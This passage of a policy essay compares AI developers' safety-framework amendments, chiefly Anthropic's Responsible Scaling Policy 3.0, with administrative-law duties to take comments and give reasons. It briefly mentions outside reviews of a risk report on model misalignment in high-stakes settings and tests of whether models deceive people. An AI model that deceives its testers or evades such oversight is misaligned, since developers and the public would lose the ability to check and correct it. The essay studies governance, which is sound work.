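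More than 600,000 people voted that April, and about 74% of them supported the new documents, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009). The vote would have been binding only if 30% of Facebook's 200 million active users, or 60 million people, had taken part. Facebook adopted the documents anyway. ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* reports that researchers had called the vote "democracy theatre". Facebook said it would lower the threshold, according to the same article, but the threshold was still 30% three years later.

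Under Facebook's new documents, a proposed change went to a vote only if more than 7,000 users commented on it. *A Democracy called Facebook* (Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos) counts eleven proposals subject to this rule, two of which reached the threshold. Facebook sometimes gave users only seven or fourteen days to comment.

The first of the two came in 2012. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, set up a website that gave people a sentence to paste into Facebook's comment page. EPIC's *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes* (2012) reported 10,500 comments on the English page and 30,000 on the German one. In the vote that June, 297,883 of 342,632 voters chose to keep the old policies, according to the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*. Facebook adopted the new policies anyway, because turnout was too small a share of its more than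 900 million users to make the result binding.

In November, Facebook proposed to abolish the votes. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, Schrage (2012) wrote for the company that the 7,000-comment trigger had rewarded the quantity of comments over quality. He added that Facebook had grown to more than a billion users and, as a public company, now answered to regulators around the world. According to The Daily Dot, the proposal drew more than 20,000 comments, which triggered one last vote.

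In 2012, Facebook users voted on proposed policy changes, including one that would end their right to vote on such changes. Of 668,872 voters, 589,141 (88%) wanted to keep the existing policies (Schrage, 2012, *Our Site Governance Vote*). The result would have been binding only if about 300 million users had voted. Facebook adopted the changes the next day and kept a seven-day comment period.

The company's complaint about quality was accurate, but its own trigger caused the problem. Because 7,000 comments would produce a vote regardless of their quality, opponents had good reason to collect short ones. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments from the final weeks and found many pasted declarations, some based on the false belief that a post could stop Facebook from using a person's data. But they also blame the company. Some users found Facebook's email about the vote in their spam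 folders after the vote had closed, and voters could only accept or reject a whole document.

Facebook and its critics disagree about whether the comments achieved anything. *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) reported that Facebook had processed more than 150,000 comments since 2009 and made "dozens of substantive changes". Engelmann and colleagues thought comments had little or no influence on decisions, and noted that Facebook didn't respond to users who complained about the process. The December announcement gave one example, new language that clarified how Facebook would share information with its affiliates. So the comments apparently improved the drafting, much as Shapiro found with agencies, but Facebook kept its main decisions.

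An AI developer could copy the comment period without the vote. A turnout rule makes little sense for a safety framework because nobody can list the people it protects.

### Feedback on the Model Spec

OpenAI has consulted the public on a different document, its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, such as when they should refuse a request or how they should discuss politics. OpenAI published a first draft in May 2024 and invited anyone to send feedback through an online form for about two weeks.

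In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a survey of more than 1,000 people in several countries. Participants ranked possible answers to difficult requests and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their preferences with the Model Spec, changed some passages where the two differed, and briefly explained why it had decided against other changes. No law required this, but it is fairly close to an agency's response to comments.

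The subject suited a survey, though. If most people think a chatbot should present several sides of a moral question, that is good evidence about how a chatbot should behave. It would be much less useful to ask 1,000 people whether a company can protect its model weights from a corrupt employee. OpenAI also chose the questions, so participants couldn't easily raise a problem that the company hadn't thought of. An open comment period is better at finding such problems.

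### What earlier comment would have added to version 3.1

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and by 2 April the company had corrected the two unclear passages readers had found in it. One was the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic confirmed that the threshold meant a doubling in the pace of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity.

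The second passage left some doubt about whether Anthropic could pause development when the policy didn't require it. Version 3.1 confirms that the company can still do so whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

If Anthropic had published version 3.0 as a draft on 25 January, readers would have had 30 days to find these problems before the policy took effect. They found them within 37 days afterwards, so they might well have found at least one during a comment period. Fixing the second passage would have made little difference, since nobody could have stopped Anthropic from pausing anyway.

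The first passage mattered more because correcting it meant choosing between two readings. Anthropic confirmed the one that is probably harder for a model to meet, so the stronger protections would apply later. Anthropic may always have intended this reading. But someone who thought doubled productivity was already dangerous could have argued for the other reading in January, before Anthropic had committed itself.

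A comment period would also have produced a record of the suggestions Anthropic rejected. The public knows about the two Anthropic accepted but has no list of the other objections readers sent, so it can't tell whether Anthropic fixed everything important or only the easy parts.

Comments would have been less likely to change the main decisions in version 3.0, such as separating Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic had evidently thought about these for a long time, and agencies rarely abandon the main parts of a proposal either. But a duty to answer comments would have required Anthropic to respond to the best argument against each decision, instead of letting it choose which arguments to discuss.

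### Who could comment usefully

The people best placed to comment on a framework would mostly need information that developers keep private.

Outside evaluators such as METR could judge whether a threshold is measurable. For Anthropic's threshold on AI research, they would want the company's internal figures on how quickly its models improve and how much of its research AI now does. For a biological weapons threshold, they would need results from trials comparing people working with and without the model. Evaluators also depend on developers for access to unreleased models, which may make them reluctant to criticise a draft in public.

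Rival companies know what safeguards cost and which ones fail. If Anthropic had asked in 2025 whether it was realistic to protect model weights from its own researchers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have given better answers than almost anyone. But they might not want to reveal their own security arrangements, and their advice would hardly be neutral. A rival might support a weaker standard because it planned to adopt one too, or demand a stricter one to slow the developer. Readers could allow for these motives if the developer published the comments with names.

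A developer's employees may know whether the company is meeting its current standard, a question Ryan Greenblatt raised about the May 2025 change. Anthropic updated its internal reporting policy in February 2026 to give staff more ways to report possible breaches of the RSP, including an informal way to ask about them. It could let staff comment on draft changes through the same channels. Some would need anonymity, and the company would have to summarise their comments for the public without identifying them or revealing its secrets.

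Governments have intelligence about who is trying to steal models or build weapons. They could warn a developer that a proposed exemption would cover people a foreign service is trying to recruit. They would rarely want to publish such a warning, so the developer might have to record only that it received confidential advice and whether it followed that advice.

The rest of the public has no special information but would bear much of the risk. Their views matter most on how much risk is acceptable and who should benefit from taking it. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would spend three months learning about AI and then select three "constitutions", the documents that set out a model's values. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to use one of them. A similar panel could consider how much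 risk safety frameworks should allow. Three months of preparation is too long for an ordinary amendment, but it could fit a yearly review.

Frazier also warns about "participation washing", or consulting people for show. An example would be a panel that advised on acceptable risk while the company privately set every threshold.

Few outsiders have time for this work, as Greenblatt's unpublished criticisms suggest. Carpenter and colleagues propose giving poorer organisations legal help and money to write more sophisticated comments. For safety frameworks, a government or a foundation would be a better funder than the developer, since critics might hesitate to offend the company that pays them.

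### Whether a company would answer

Companies have a mixed record of responding to criticism voluntarily. OpenAI explained some of its decisions on the Model Spec, and Anthropic corrected version 3.0 within weeks. Facebook promised responses at the start, but three years later it was ignoring complaints about the process itself. All three companies could choose which criticisms to discuss, and a company under pressure will be tempted to answer the easy ones.

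Answering comments should be manageable. Unlike the EPA, a developer wouldn't have to defend its answers against lawsuits from every affected industry, so it could keep them short. Anthropic could have answered Greenblatt's questions about the May 2025 change in perhaps a page, including whether it had been meeting the old standard. That answer might have been embarrassing, which is a reason to require developers to respond rather than just invite them to.

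A developer could help outsiders hold it to such a duty by publishing the comments alongside its answers, as FINRA does with the letters it receives. Readers could then see which objections it had skipped. It would need to withhold dangerous details and some commenters' identities, but it could still state each comment's subject and say that it had left something out.

California's SB 53 could also give a promise to answer comments some legal force, because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If Anthropic put the promise in its Frontier Compliance Framework, the attorney general could probably act when the company ignored a significant comment. Critics might have no recourse except bad publicity if the promise appeared only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

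## Giving reasons for a change

An agency has to explain its decision even if nobody comments on the proposal. US courts have set out in some detail what the explanation must cover when an agency reverses an earlier policy. A developer could meet the same standard without a comment period, because it would mostly have to write down its reasons for the change.

### Four reversals

The Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983) was about a car safety rule. In 1977, the Department of Transportation told carmakers to start fitting new cars with either airbags or seatbelts that fasten themselves. The department's road safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, but it cancelled the requirement in 1981, before it took effect.

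NHTSA had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981, carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and drivers could easily detach most of these belts permanently. NHTSA was no longer confident that many more people would wear a belt, so it didn't think the requirement was worth its cost of about $1 billion.

The Court accepted that this might be a reason to stop allowing detachable belts. But NHTSA still thought airbags worked, and it hadn't written a single sentence about requiring airbags alone. Lawyers defending the decision told the Court that airbags might be hard to install in small cars and that the public might dislike them. The Court wouldn't consider these arguments, because NHTSA hadn't made them itself. It sent the case back to NHTSA, and all nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have explained why it rejected airbags.

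The Supreme Court's *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009) limits how much an agency has to prove when it changes a policy. For many years, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had not treated a single swear word, used as an exclamation, as a breach of the ban on indecent broadcasts. In 2004 it announced that one word could be enough. It then found that two awards shows on Fox had broken the ban, without imposing a penalty. An appeals court set aside those findings, partly because it wanted the FCC to explain why its old reasons no longer held and why the new policy served the law at least as well.

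The Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four. An agency must show that it knows it is changing its position and that it has good reasons for the new one. The law must allow the new policy, and the agency must believe it is an improvement. But the agency doesn't have to convince a court that its new reasons are better than its old ones.

The Court said that an agency must explain more if its new policy rests on findings that contradict its earlier ones, or if the old policy created serious reliance interests, meaning things people did or gave up because they expected it to continue. But the Court didn't require evidence that nobody could get. Researchers can't expose one group of children to swearing on television and shield another from it for years, so the FCC could rely on a sensible prediction about the effects.

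The Supreme Court based its decision in *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro* (2016) on car dealerships' reliance on an earlier policy. The case was about whether dealerships had to pay overtime to service advisors, who discuss repairs with customers. From 1978, the Department of Labor accepted that they didn't. In 2008 it proposed to put this in its regulations, but in 2011 it adopted the opposite rule. Dealerships had agreed pay on the old understanding for three decades, and some now faced claims for unpaid overtime.

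The law firm Faegre Drinker quotes the Court as finding that the department had given "barely any explanation" for the change. The Court sent the case back and told the lower court to give the department's new interpretation no special weight. A year earlier, in the case about mortgage-loan officers, the Court had let the same department change an interpretation without taking comments, but the department still had to give reasons.

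The last case is even closer to a safety framework's situation. In 2012, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created DACA, a programme for people who had come to the United States as children without authorisation. They could apply for two years' protection from deportation, and those accepted could also get work permits. About 700,000 people took part. Wolfman (2021) points out in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* that DHS created the programme through a memorandum, without a public comment process.

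DHS decided to end DACA in 2017, after the attorney general concluded that it was unlawful. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), five of the nine Supreme Court justices held that DHS had not explained this decision properly. The attorney general's legal objection was mainly to the benefits, such as work permits, but DHS hadn't considered withdrawing only those and keeping the protection from deportation. It also hadn't considered that people had started degrees, careers and businesses because of the programme. The Court refused to consider further reasons that a new secretary gave in 2018, because they came after the decision.

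The government argued that nobody was entitled to rely on DACA, because the memorandum granted no rights and the protection lasted only two years at a time. The Court replied that this might weaken people's reliance, but that DHS still had to weigh that reliance and could then have decided that other concerns mattered more. Fishman (2023) criticises the ruling in *(Chief Justice) Roberts’ Rules of Reliance*, but notes that, according to the chief justice, all parties agreed DHS could end the programme.

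### Five questions for a developer

These cases suggest five questions about a developer's explanation:

- Did the developer admit that it was changing its position?
- If it once relied on facts that it no longer believes, did it explain why?
- Did it consider milder changes, especially ones that its existing policy already allowed?
- Did it weigh what people had done because they expected the old policy to continue?
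- Did it give these reasons when it made the change, and were they its real reasons?

A developer could answer all of these questions without showing that its new policy is better than the old one. Under the standard in *Fox*, a critic could think the developer had made its framework much worse and still have to accept that it had explained the change properly. NHTSA could have cancelled the airbag requirement if it had given a rational reason for rejecting airbags.

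Courts can be this lenient partly because Congress has already told the agency what to aim for. In *State Farm*, the Court said that an agency normally acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider. Nobody sets a developer's aims in this way, so the nearest substitute is the purpose the developer states in its own framework. Winning customers might be a company's honest reason for dropping a safeguard, but it would be a poor reason for changing a policy meant to limit catastrophic risk.

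### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is the best test of these questions, because it is probably the most disputed change any developer has made to a safety framework. In earlier versions, Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it didn't have those measures. Version 3.0 no longer contains that language.

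GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, describes the change as a new starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future protections, which it might lower if competitors didn't have similar ones. It now starts from weaker protections and will strengthen them if its competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. For example, it now presents protection against theft of its models by hostile states only as a recommendation for the whole industry.

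Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. In an appendix to version 3.0, it says it will hold back development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' overall level of protection, but only if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety.

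A highly capable model here means one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic would also need to know a lot about its competitors to tell whether the conditions apply, and it acknowledges that it often won't have enough information.

Anthropic also took on new duties to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with its goals for reducing risk.

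People disagree about how firm Anthropic's old promise to pause was. In the first version of its framework, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards in response to less careful rivals. GovAI therefore considers the old commitments conditional in principle, but also thinks that many people understood the promise as binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them.

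### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly justified the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. If a careful developer paused while the rest carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

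In the post that introduced version 3.0, Anthropic also reviewed what it had got wrong in 2023. It had hoped that its capability thresholds would help companies and governments agree about when AI had become dangerous, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't easily argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

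The company had also expected governments to do more. It wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had gained little traction with the federal government. It doubted that one company could provide the protections its most advanced models would require. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

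Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave another reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to adopt very expensive measures or pause if it concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. GovAI explains that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to reach that conclusion, so its published assessments might have made the models look safer than they were. Karnofsky hoped that Anthropic would describe the risks more honestly if it didn't have to stop work whenever it found them.

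Karnofsky also thought that a pause by one company could backfire. He expected that many people would dismiss Anthropic as alarmist and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He didn't rule out ever pausing unilaterally, but he doubted that anyone could specify the right conditions in advance. He argued more broadly that rigid promises can lead a company to spend heavily on the wrong protections.

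### Mixed reactions

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who analysed version 3.0 for GovAI, were at first rather negative about it but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception for competitors' behaviour, which would give it a reason to understate the extra risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and introduce other measures. They preferred the third option.

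They still worried that without the promise, Anthropic would be more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk, since it would attract less criticism for doing so. They also worried that other companies might copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports, and that Anthropic would mostly assess its own progress, because version 3.0 requires an outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances. Finally, they argued that if Anthropic thinks the basic problem is collective action, it should push harder for regulation.

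Other critics say that Anthropic broke a promise. Some report that employees had privately described the policy as a firm commitment that would constrain the company. They say that people chose jobs or supported the company because of it, and that some accepted conditional promises as a compromise instead of pressing for an immediate slowdown. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in the complaints that people had relied on the policy, but said he had seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans as a result.

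Some of the same critics also praised Anthropic for announcing the change before it needed to. It could have left the promise in place until it wanted to release a model that didn't meet the conditions. Outsiders would then have found it much harder to separate its general reasons for the change from its wish to release that model.

### How well Anthropic explained itself

Anthropic admitted the main change in the introduction to version 3.0, where it wrote that its approach differed from the previous policy's and that it could no longer commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. But it did not say plainly, there or in the accompanying post, that it had dropped its commitment to pause. Karnofsky was clearer, and called the move away from implied promises to pause the biggest change in the new version.

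Anthropic was less open about smaller changes, and Zhu found that its account gave no hint of 27 of the 86 material changes. For example, Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the risks that the policy covers. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may no longer think these risks are likely to be catastrophic, but notes that the policy doesn't explain the removal. Under the agencies' standard, an outsider's plausible guess doesn't count as the agency's reason.

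Anthropic's explanation was strongest on the facts that had turned out differently from what it expected. It said that the thresholds were less clear and governments had done less than it had hoped, and that some protections looked out of reach. It also admitted that these were failures of its original plan. NHTSA would have had less trouble in court if it had explained its own change as thoroughly.

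But Anthropic's evidence on security doesn't quite match the change it made. The RAND passage concerns SL5, the level meant to stop the world's most capable attackers. According to GovAI, Anthropic moved a lower level, SL4, from its own commitments to its industry-wide recommendations. The fact that SL5 is impossible today doesn't show that SL4 is impossible too. Karnofsky made a more relevant argument, that Anthropic had no plausible way to protect its models from state-backed attackers in time without a pause or something close to it. The company could have made that argument in its official account and given some evidence for it.

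The forecast about competitors is easier to defend. Anthropic can't prove what competitors would do if it paused, just as the FCC couldn't run its study of children. Under *Fox*, a sensible prediction would probably be enough. However, *State Farm* suggests that Anthropic should also have explained why it acted on the prediction before the situation arose. Karnofsky answered that the old promise was already distorting the company's plans and assessments, so waiting had a downside.

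Anthropic's treatment of milder alternatives is a bigger weakness. It considered defining its future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as against the spirit of the policy. It didn't discuss the exception it already had. If the problem was that competitors might not pause, the obvious alternative was to keep the promise and use the exception when a competitor actually went ahead. Anthropic even described the old policy as applying "without regard to" what other developers did, which leaves the exception out.

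This is very similar to the mistake that NHTSA made with airbags and DHS made with protection from deportation, when each agency ignored a narrower option already in its own policy. There are good arguments against the exception, and Williams and Freund gave one. Karnofsky leaned against waiting to use the exception, but said that doing so would not obviously have been wrong. A reader of the company's own account wouldn't learn that the option existed.

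Anthropic also didn't discuss reliance on the policy. It could have said that it had always called the policy a living document, and that anyone who read the exception should have known the promise had limits. These are fair points, but the Court's answer to the government about DACA applies here too. A warning that a policy may change makes relying on it less reasonable, but doesn't show that nobody did.

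Reliance on Anthropic's promise is harder to measure than reliance in the court cases. A car dealer can show what it agreed to pay its staff, but someone who felt safer because of the promise may have done nothing differently. People who took a job at the company or changed what they campaigned for because of it have the strongest claims. Anthropic also counted its policy's influence on laws in California, New York and the European Union as a success, so it could have considered whether lawmakers had settled for transparency partly because companies were already promising to pause.

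A comment period would have helped here. Karnofsky wanted to know who had relied on which commitments, and outsiders could have told Anthropic this before it decided. Anthropic might then have made the same decision but given employees more warning, or kept the promise for a limited time.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic gave its real reasons, because they can't see its internal discussions. It published the reasons on the day the new version took effect, so it didn't invent them later in response to criticism. But the two accounts from people involved differ in emphasis. The company wrote that a collective action problem drove the change. Karnofsky, who said he was speaking only for himself, put the old policy's design flaws first and regarded the lack of political support as already known.

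Both accounts could easily be true, since a decision this large usually has several reasons. But the official account doesn't mention the incentive to understate a model's abilities. If that was an important reason, it was also the most awkward one to publish, and the public needed to know it to judge Anthropic's past assessments.

An agency that published the same explanation might well have lost in court because it ignored the exception and failed to consider reliance on the old policy, though its main argument would probably have survived. As in the DACA case, the court would have told the agency to reconsider its decision, not to keep the old policy. Anthropic could have addressed both omissions in perhaps two pages, and would probably still have dropped the promise.

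### Changes without reasons, and reasons agreed in advance

xAI published no account at all with its four revisions, so it fails at the first question and gives readers nothing to which they could apply the others. Someone who compares two versions can find a missing sentence, but can't tell whether xAI removed it because of new evidence, because it was too expensive to follow, or by accident.

When a company doesn't explain a change, it is hard to give it credit even for improvements. Suppose xAI replaced one test of whether a model deceives people with another. The new test might be more accurate, or the company's next model might have been about to fail the old one. If xAI published a paragraph giving the date of the decision, the problem with the old test and the latest model's results on both, outsiders could judge which explanation was more likely.

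OpenAI has taken almost the opposite approach for one kind of change by setting the conditions for it in advance. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework lets it lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if it confirms what the rival has done, judges that the overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully, announces the adjustment and stays more protective than the rival. It must also share information to support its claim that it is still more protective.

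These conditions address some of the five questions in advance. OpenAI would have to admit the change and establish a particular fact about a competitor, whereas Anthropic acted on a forecast. People who read the framework have some warning that OpenAI might use the clause, so they have less reason to rely on the original safeguards. OpenAI also couldn't lower its safeguards all the way to the rival's level.

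But the clause doesn't require OpenAI to explain why a smaller adjustment wouldn't be enough, or to publish the evidence behind its judgment about overall risk. The incentive that worried Williams and Freund would also matter most in that judgment. A company that wants to relax an expensive safeguard has a strong incentive to conclude that the extra risk is small, and if several companies reach the same conclusion at about the same time, the combined risk may not be small.

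The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival has a similar weakness. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet the condition. A better clause would require OpenAI to list each safeguard it was lowering, along with the added risk it expected and the milder option it had rejected.

### Whether required reasons would be honest

Developers might object that if they had to give reasons, lawyers would write them. The explanations would become longer and more cautious, and the public would learn less than it does now.

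Anthropic's own documents give this objection some support. The company gave only a vague reason for its new risk tiers in the changelog it keeps to comply with SB 53. Its voluntary post about version 3.0, published a month earlier, was much more open about what had gone wrong. Karnofsky was more open still, writing that he wished the original policy hadn't given such a strong impression of unilateral commitments, and that he wasn't sure the effort spent protecting models against certain jailbreaks had been worthwhile. A lawyer expecting a lawsuit would probably have advised against publishing either remark.

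However, SB 53 requires only a justification, so a company can comply with a sentence that would fit almost any change. A specific question, such as which alternatives the company considered, is harder to answer emptily. The Supreme Court dealt with a similarly empty answer from an agency in *State Farm*, where the government argued that "substantial uncertainty" about the benefits of automatic belts justified cancelling the requirement. The Court replied that an agency can't just recite those words, and must explain what the evidence shows and how it leads to the decision.

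Some evidence also suggests that having to explain a change affects what a company does, even if no court is involved. Karnofsky said that when colleagues discussed loosening one of the protections described in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, somebody would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to the report. He thought this discouraged changes that increased risk, but did not completely prevent them. This is one insider's impression, but it describes the effect a duty to give reasons is supposed to have.

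Anthropic extended this practice in version 3.0. Each Risk Report must cover noteworthy changes to the company's protections since the last report and how they affect the overall level of risk. Anthropic also says it will try not to make the goals in its roadmap less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them", which at least discourages one particularly bad reason for a change. But it promises only to record the differences when it amends the policy itself. It would be a small step for Anthropic to apply the same standard to those amendments and answer the five questions whenever it weakens a commitment.

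A developer could reduce the risk of legalistic writing by keeping its official answers short and letting its staff publish their own views, as Karnofsky did. A legislature that made the answers compulsory could also bar the use of a candid admission about an old policy's flaws as evidence that the company had broken that policy. Otherwise, a company would take a greater legal risk by writing "we found this safeguard too difficult" than by writing "we have updated our approach".

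## Who could review a change, and what they could do about it

A developer could post a poor explanation of a change on its website and leave it uncorrected. If an agency explains a change poorly, a court can order it to reconsider, provided someone is entitled to sue.

### What a court adds

To challenge a federal agency in court, a person must show that its action has harmed them or probably will, and that a ruling would help. This is hard to show when the harm is a small risk to everyone. In 2006, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged a rule on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. An expert estimated that the rule gave each person about a 1 in 200,000 chance of developing skin cancer. The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case because the group had nearly half a million members, so a few of them would probably develop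 skin cancer because of the rule. The court then ruled against the group on other grounds.

Nobody can calculate odds like these for a weaker safeguard against biological weapons. So even if Congress let people sue developers over framework changes, federal courts might refuse to hear many critics' cases. A state legislature would have more freedom to let critics sue, because state courts don't have to follow the federal rules on who can sue.

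Once a case begins, the court can see the agency's record. In 2019, the Supreme Court reviewed a plan to add a citizenship question to the census. The commerce secretary said he wanted the question because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights. But the documents showed that he had wanted it from the start and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court sent the decision back to the Commerce Department because the stated reason seemed contrived. A developer's internal messages might be just as revealing, but outsiders normally have no right to see them.

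Judges are much more cautious about technical questions. In 1983, the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation. It held that judges should generally be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Most predictions about AI risk would fall into this category, so a court that reviewed a framework in the same way would rarely find that a developer had set its threshold in the wrong place.

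If the agency loses, the court usually sets the change aside, and the old rule applies again. But the court can instead send the change back to the agency and leave it in force while the agency repairs its explanation. The appeals court in Washington did this in 1993 with a rule on fees for nuclear licence holders. It considered how serious the flaw was and how disruptive cancelling the rule would be, since that would have meant refunding a year's fees.

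The choice between these remedies would determine whether a weakened safety framework stayed in force. If a court had set aside version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's implied promise to pause would have applied again. Anthropic could have kept using the new version if the court had only asked it to write a better explanation.

### Following a rule until it changes

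American agencies must also follow their own regulations until they change them. The principle is named after Joseph Accardi, whom the government wanted to deport in the early 1950s. The attorney general's regulations let an immigration board decide for itself whether to spare people like him. Accardi alleged that the attorney general had circulated a list of "unsavory characters" to deport that included Accardi before the board ruled. In 1954, the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the attorney general couldn't dictate the board's decision while those regulations were in force. Accardi got a hearing on his allegation but failed to prove it.

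The principle has limits. In 1981, the Supreme Court ruled against a woman who had lost benefits because a Social Security official didn't tell her to apply in writing. The agency's claims manual instructed officials to do so, but the manual had no legal force. Safety frameworks used to be much more like this manual than like the regulations in Accardi. California's SB 53 has changed that for large developers by requiring them to follow their own frameworks.

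A rule like *Accardi* would stop a developer from using an amendment to excuse an earlier breach. Under such a rule, when Anthropic finished its 2024 evaluations three days late and then extended the deadline, the new deadline would have applied only to later evaluations. But the rule wouldn't stop a developer from amending its framework and relying on the new text the same day. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects developers to be cautious with a model that is obviously risky but hasn't technically crossed the threshold. He would still prefer that they honour thresholds they disagree with.

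English law goes further and sometimes holds a public body to a promise it wants to abandon. In 1993, a health authority in Devon moved Pamela Coughlan and seven other severely disabled patients to a home called Mardon House, promising that they could live there for as long as they chose. Five years later, the authority decided to close the home because of the cost. The Court of Appeal ruled in 1999 that breaking the promise would be so unfair as to amount to an abuse of power.

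The *Coughlan* court treated some promises as more binding than others. A public body that changes a general policy may only have to take the old one into account. If it promised to consult people first, a court will normally make it do so. If it promised a benefit, such as a home for life, a court will protect that benefit unless the public interest in breaking the promise is strong enough. The *Coughlan* court expected most cases of this last kind to involve promises to only a few people, which are more like contracts.

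A promise in a safety framework is made to practically everyone, so even under *Coughlan* a developer could probably withdraw it after giving it some thought. A promise to take comments for 30 days before weakening the framework would be much easier to enforce, because a court could order the consultation without deciding what the framework should contain.

Both doctrines apply to public bodies, though English courts have extended judicial review to some private ones. In 1987 they extended it to the panel that policed company takeovers in the City of London, which had no statutory powers. But that panel regulated a whole market, while an AI developer's framework regulates only the developer.

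### The board and the Trust

Anthropic's board is the only body that must approve changes to the RSP. The directors can ask for any information and refuse a change for any reason. They aren't very independent, though, since the chief executive sits on the board and is one of the two people who propose changes. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This duty allows them to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't specify when they must.

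The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent. Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, and they hold no equity in the company. The trustees receive regular briefings and can request an outside review of any Risk Report.

The Trust can also veto some decisions. Anthropic needs its approval to choose outside reviewers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the Trust and the board must also approve the Risk Report if the company wants to go ahead with a model largely because rivals' models already pose similar risks. But the Trust has no veto over changes to the policy, so the board could remove both requirements after consulting the trustees.

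The trustees' strongest response would be to change the board, because Anthropic designed the Trust to select and remove a majority of the directors. That power probably makes the board listen, but it is poorly suited to minor objections, and trustees who disliked a single amendment would presumably hesitate to remove directors over it.

### Outside evaluators

Anthropic's external reviewers examine its Risk Reports, not drafts of its policy. The company must get a full external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. Reviewers see almost everything the company removed from the public version. They comment on the reasoning, any disagreements, and whether the redactions are reasonable. Anthropic asks them to publish within 30 days.

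Anthropic has gone beyond this minimum. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the February 2026 report's section on AI that speeds up AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic was revising the report at the time, and METR (2026) promised a further review if the published changes materially affected its opinions.

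The terms have since changed. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the team had six members and that Anthropic couldn't veto their conclusions.

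Anthropic could still redact confidential information. METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and it states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that evidence was missing and, in most cases, describe what kind of evidence it was.

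*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. An accountant might have to withdraw from an audit over ties like those METR acknowledges: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them.

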